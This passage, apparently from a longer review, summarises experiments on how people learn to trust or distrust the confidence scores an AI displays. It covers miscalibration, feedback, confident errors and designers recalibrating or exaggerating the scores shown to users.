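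| Displayed confidence | AI right | Belief before feedback | Belief at trial 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 65% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 71% | 32% |
| 70% | 23% | 77% | 62% |
| 80% | 96% | 83% | 88% |
| 90% | 100% | 89% | 99% |

These accuracies are for exact scores. Participants saw scores rounded to the nearest 10%, which only slightly changes the accuracies for scores of 70% (to 26%) and 80% (to 95%).

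The AI's confidence scores averaged just under 70%, but it was right half the time, so it was overconfident overall. All the overconfidence came from scores of about 70% and below. At 80% and 90%, the AI was right more often than its scores implied. Users of this AI had to learn to distrust middling scores but could safely trust the highest ones. Users have to learn the opposite when an AI's accuracy levels off at its highest scores.

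The large drop in baseline trust in this condition must have come mainly from errors at mid-range scores. Li and Steyvers say that participants rapidly lost trust when they saw confident mistakes, but only about 0.7% of trials combined a wrong answer with a displayed score of 80% or more. At that rate, about 70% of participants would have finished all 50 trials without seeing one.

Participants learned the position of the threshold better than its steepness. On average, their fitted beliefs crossed 50% at a score of about 66% for the overconfident AI, where the ideal was 73%, and about 29% for the underconfident AI, where the ideal was 27%. Their slopes, just under 3, were only about a third as steep as the AI's.

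But the shallow slope may not describe what people believed. The model assumes that someone who thinks an answer is 62% likely to be right accepts such answers 62% of the time. It has no separate term for inconsistency, so someone who applies a sharp cut-off but sometimes slips will look like someone who believes the chance of being right changes gradually with the confidence score. The two are hard to tell apart from yes-or-no responses alone.

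The model also can't represent the shapes that matter most for AI confidence. A straight line in log-odds can rise, fall or stay level, but it can't change direction, so no values of *b* and *w* produce an inverted U. They also can't produce a curve that rises and then levels off at 80%, because any positive slope takes the belief towards 100% as the score approaches 100%. If a participant had learned such a curve, the fitted model would have represented it as a shallower slope or less baseline trust.

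### When people did not adjust

People seem much worse at this in other experiments. Li and colleagues found that only about a quarter of people noticed that an AI was overconfident. Participants guessed which of three American cities a photo showed, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's choice and confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

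In the first experiment, the 126 participants never found out which answers were right. They could compare the AI's answers only with their own, and people working alone on these photos were right about 65% of the time. Most people with an overconfident or underconfident AI thought its confidence was about right and relied on it accordingly. Participants took the AI's advice 70% of the time when it was overconfident, 57% when it was well calibrated and 40% when it was underconfident. Advice raised their accuracy by 12 percentage points with the well-calibrated AI and by about 7 with each of the other two.

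In the second experiment, the experimenters first told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and also gave them feedback on ten practice tasks. This time, about three-quarters identified the miscalibration correctly, probably mostly because they had been told. The feedback probably contributed little, because even an AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

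Telling them didn't improve their decisions. Participants with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often than in the first experiment, but they rejected more of its correct advice. Advice raised their accuracy by 8 points instead of 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also came to trust the AI's answers less, although the AI was as accurate as before.

The warning may have contributed to this result. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that displays 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the gap for the AI in the experiment was 10. Anyone who took the example literally would have corrected twice as much as necessary. The warning also didn't give the AI's accuracy at particular scores, so participants knew the scores were too high but not how much to trust an answer displayed at 85%.

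In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and an AI that was right on ten of them. Participants first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was "calibrated" but by only 2 when it was "miscalibrated".

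Every participant saw the same AI, and the comparison was between two kinds of trial. Fregosi and colleagues called a trial calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Eight trials were calibrated and seven were miscalibrated, so over the whole session the confidence labels were almost useless as a guide to whether the AI was right, and participants had almost no relation to learn. The result shows that people followed the labels, which helped them only on the calibrated trials.

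Participants followed the AI's confidence scores closely. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one with low confidence, they kept their own answer about six times as often as they switched. When the AI offered the right answer with high confidence, they switched about twice as often as they kept their own. The low- and high-confidence trials also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so the puzzles could explain some of the difference between 20 points and 2.

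Lack of feedback can explain both of these results, but it is a less likely explanation in an experiment with human advisers. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, had 60 people watch two fictitious advisers decide which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. On each of 120 trials, participants saw both advisers' answers and confidence, and then the correct answer. Every 30 trials, they also saw how often each adviser had been right and how confident each had been on average. They then made 60 bets, without seeing the pictures, on trials where the advisers disagreed.

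In the main comparisons, the two advisers were equally accurate, but only one was well calibrated. The other's confidence was about 15 points too low for half of the participants and 15 points too high for the rest. To choose well, participants had to add or subtract those 15 points before comparing the advisers. Establishing a gap of that size takes roughly 40 to 60 answers by the formula in the previous section, and participants had seen 120.

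Participants didn't correct for an adviser's overconfidence or underconfidence. When one adviser was overconfident, participants chose on average as if both advisers' confidence meant the same thing. When one was underconfident, participants slightly favoured the other adviser, which made their choices worse.

A control condition helps to explain this. When the advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate, participants shifted their choices towards the more accurate one by about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. So they had noticed how often each adviser was right and could use that knowledge, but they failed to compare each adviser's accuracy with that adviser's confidence.

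| Study | Outcomes during learning | What the confidence revealed | Did people adjust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | After each of 50 judgments | Almost always whether the answer was right | Yes, but many failed when scores were reversed |
| Li and colleagues, first experiment | None | Little, and 10 points too high or too low on average | Mostly not |
| Fregosi and colleagues | None described | Almost nothing overall | They followed the labels |
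| Stanciu and Fiser | On 120 trials, while watching | A moderate amount, and 15 points too high or too low for one adviser | No |

Feedback seems to be necessary, but Stanciu and Fiser's participants had plenty of it and still didn't adjust. One difference is that they only watched during the learning phase and weren't shown the outcomes once they started betting, so they couldn't find out that their way of choosing cost them money. Li and Steyvers's participants, by contrast, saw their score change after every judgment.

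The tasks also differed in what people had to estimate. With a single AI and a yes-or-no response, a person who is accepting too many wrong answers can raise the score she requires without knowing how far the AI's confidence is from its accuracy. Someone choosing between two advisers has to estimate that gap for at least one of them and use the estimate on every trial.

The strength of the signal may matter most. When almost every answer above a certain score is right and almost every answer below it is wrong, people can clearly see from each trial which side of the threshold a score is on. They learn much less from each trial with an adviser who is right 70% of the time at one level of confidence and 80% at another, and most AI systems are more like this adviser. These studies differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed. Repeating Li and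 Steyvers's experiment with a slope of 1 instead of 8 would help show how much the strength of the signal matters.

Experimenters would also have to ask for a probability or a bet, because yes-or-no judgments can hide whether a person has learned a curve that stays above 50%.

### Errors at the top of the scale

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence. They judged each answer right or wrong, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then saw the outcome. One group saw only answers that the researchers called calibrated. Another group saw ten of these, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more calibrated ones.

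The five errors had lasting effects. Participants who saw them bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. After the errors, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2. Five right answers with very low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

In further tests with between one and nine errors, a single error had no reliable effect on how much people bet. After nine errors, participants earned 2.9 cents per question, compared with 5.3 in a group that saw none. Their judgments later partly recovered, from 72% correct up to question 40 to 84% after it.

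The distrust also spread between types of question. When the AI made confident errors only on maths questions or only on trivia, people bet less on both types, although the drop was larger for the type with the errors. Li and Steyvers's model would predict some spread like this, because an error that lowers baseline trust lowers trust at every confidence score.

Among the calibrated answers, right ones had scores spread evenly between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. Every answer above 55% was therefore right and every answer below 45% was wrong. Because 70% of all the answers were right, about two-thirds of those in between were right. The scores were thus not calibrated in the usual sense. They followed another threshold, which explains how the control group could judge 89% of answers correctly.

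Adding the five errors gives the AI's curve over the whole session a different shape.

| Displayed confidence | Right answers expected | Wrong answers expected | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–70% | 14.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 70–85% | 14.4 | 2.5 | 85% |
| 85–100% | 0 | 2.5 | 0% |

The calibrated answers never had scores above 85%, so every answer in that range was wrong. Over the session, the AI's accuracy rose with its confidence up to 85% and then fell to zero, forming a lopsided inverted U. A participant who remembered the five errors well could have learned to distrust scores above 85% and kept trusting the rest.

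The experiment can't show whether anyone did, because after the errors participants saw only calibrated answers, none with a score above 85%. It does show that people became more cautious about scores that were still reliable. The timing probably encouraged this, because five errors in a row can look as if the AI has broken down. People would have had a better chance to notice what the errors had in common if the errors had been scattered through the session.

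None of these experiments gave people an AI whose accuracy levelled off or fell at high confidence scores and then measured how accurate they thought it was at those scores.

### Changing the displayed score

If people are slow to learn what a score is worth, a designer could change the score instead. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, 2022) tried this with questions about paintings, photos of cities, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. Participants answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. They left it unchanged about half of the time.

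Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network on these data to predict when people would change their answers and by how much. They then looked for the version of the confidence score that would lead to the most accurate final answers. To produce this version, they multiplied the log-odds of the original score by one number, then added a second number that always favoured the recommended answer. The new score jumped well above 50% as soon as the advice favoured either option.

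In new experiments, the exaggerated scores improved final accuracy. With British participants, accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than with the original scores (8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities). The advice about paintings was right 90% of the time, and people working alone had been right only 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them take more advice would help. Li and colleagues found that overconfidence made decisions worse, but in their experiment the AI's advantage was only about 5 points.

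Participants also never learned which of their answers were right. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results suggest that when people get this feedback, an AI that exaggerates its confidence could lose their trust after a handful of errors. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people adapt over time, and they say their method isn't ready for practical use.

Their adjustment also keeps the scores in the same order, so an AI that is less accurate at 100% than at 90% will still be less accurate at its highest scores. To remove a bend, a designer has to replace each score with the measured share of right answers at that score. In the flat-topped example from the previous section, scores of 90% and 100% would both become 80%. An inverted U would become a rising line, because the most confident answers would get lower scores that match their accuracy. The user could then rely on the expectation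 she probably started with, that higher scores mean more accurate answers.

Even a perfectly calibrated score may not be enough if people have information of their own. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Participants saw 21 of the cards and a calibrated AI's confidence that the drawn card was red. For one group, they biased which cards people saw so that, among piles with the same AI score, those that showed more red cards contained fewer red cards overall.

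On average, participants were still more likely to guess red when they felt more confident in red and when the AI's score for red was higher. When their first guess was wrong, they were at least 15 percentage points less likely to end up with the best guess than people in groups without this reversal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then adjusted the AI's score to account for how confident participants already were, which helped by only about 2 points.

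A displayed score can also affect how confident people are in their own judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They first practised with correct answers, then with predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted category.

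Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated themselves. Their expected calibration error fell by about 5 percentage points, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers. They didn't become more accurate than the other groups. They seem to have picked up the AI's general level of caution, which suited novices who were right about 70% of the time. The recalibrated scores matched the AI's accuracy better, but novices who copied that level of certainty would have been far too confident.
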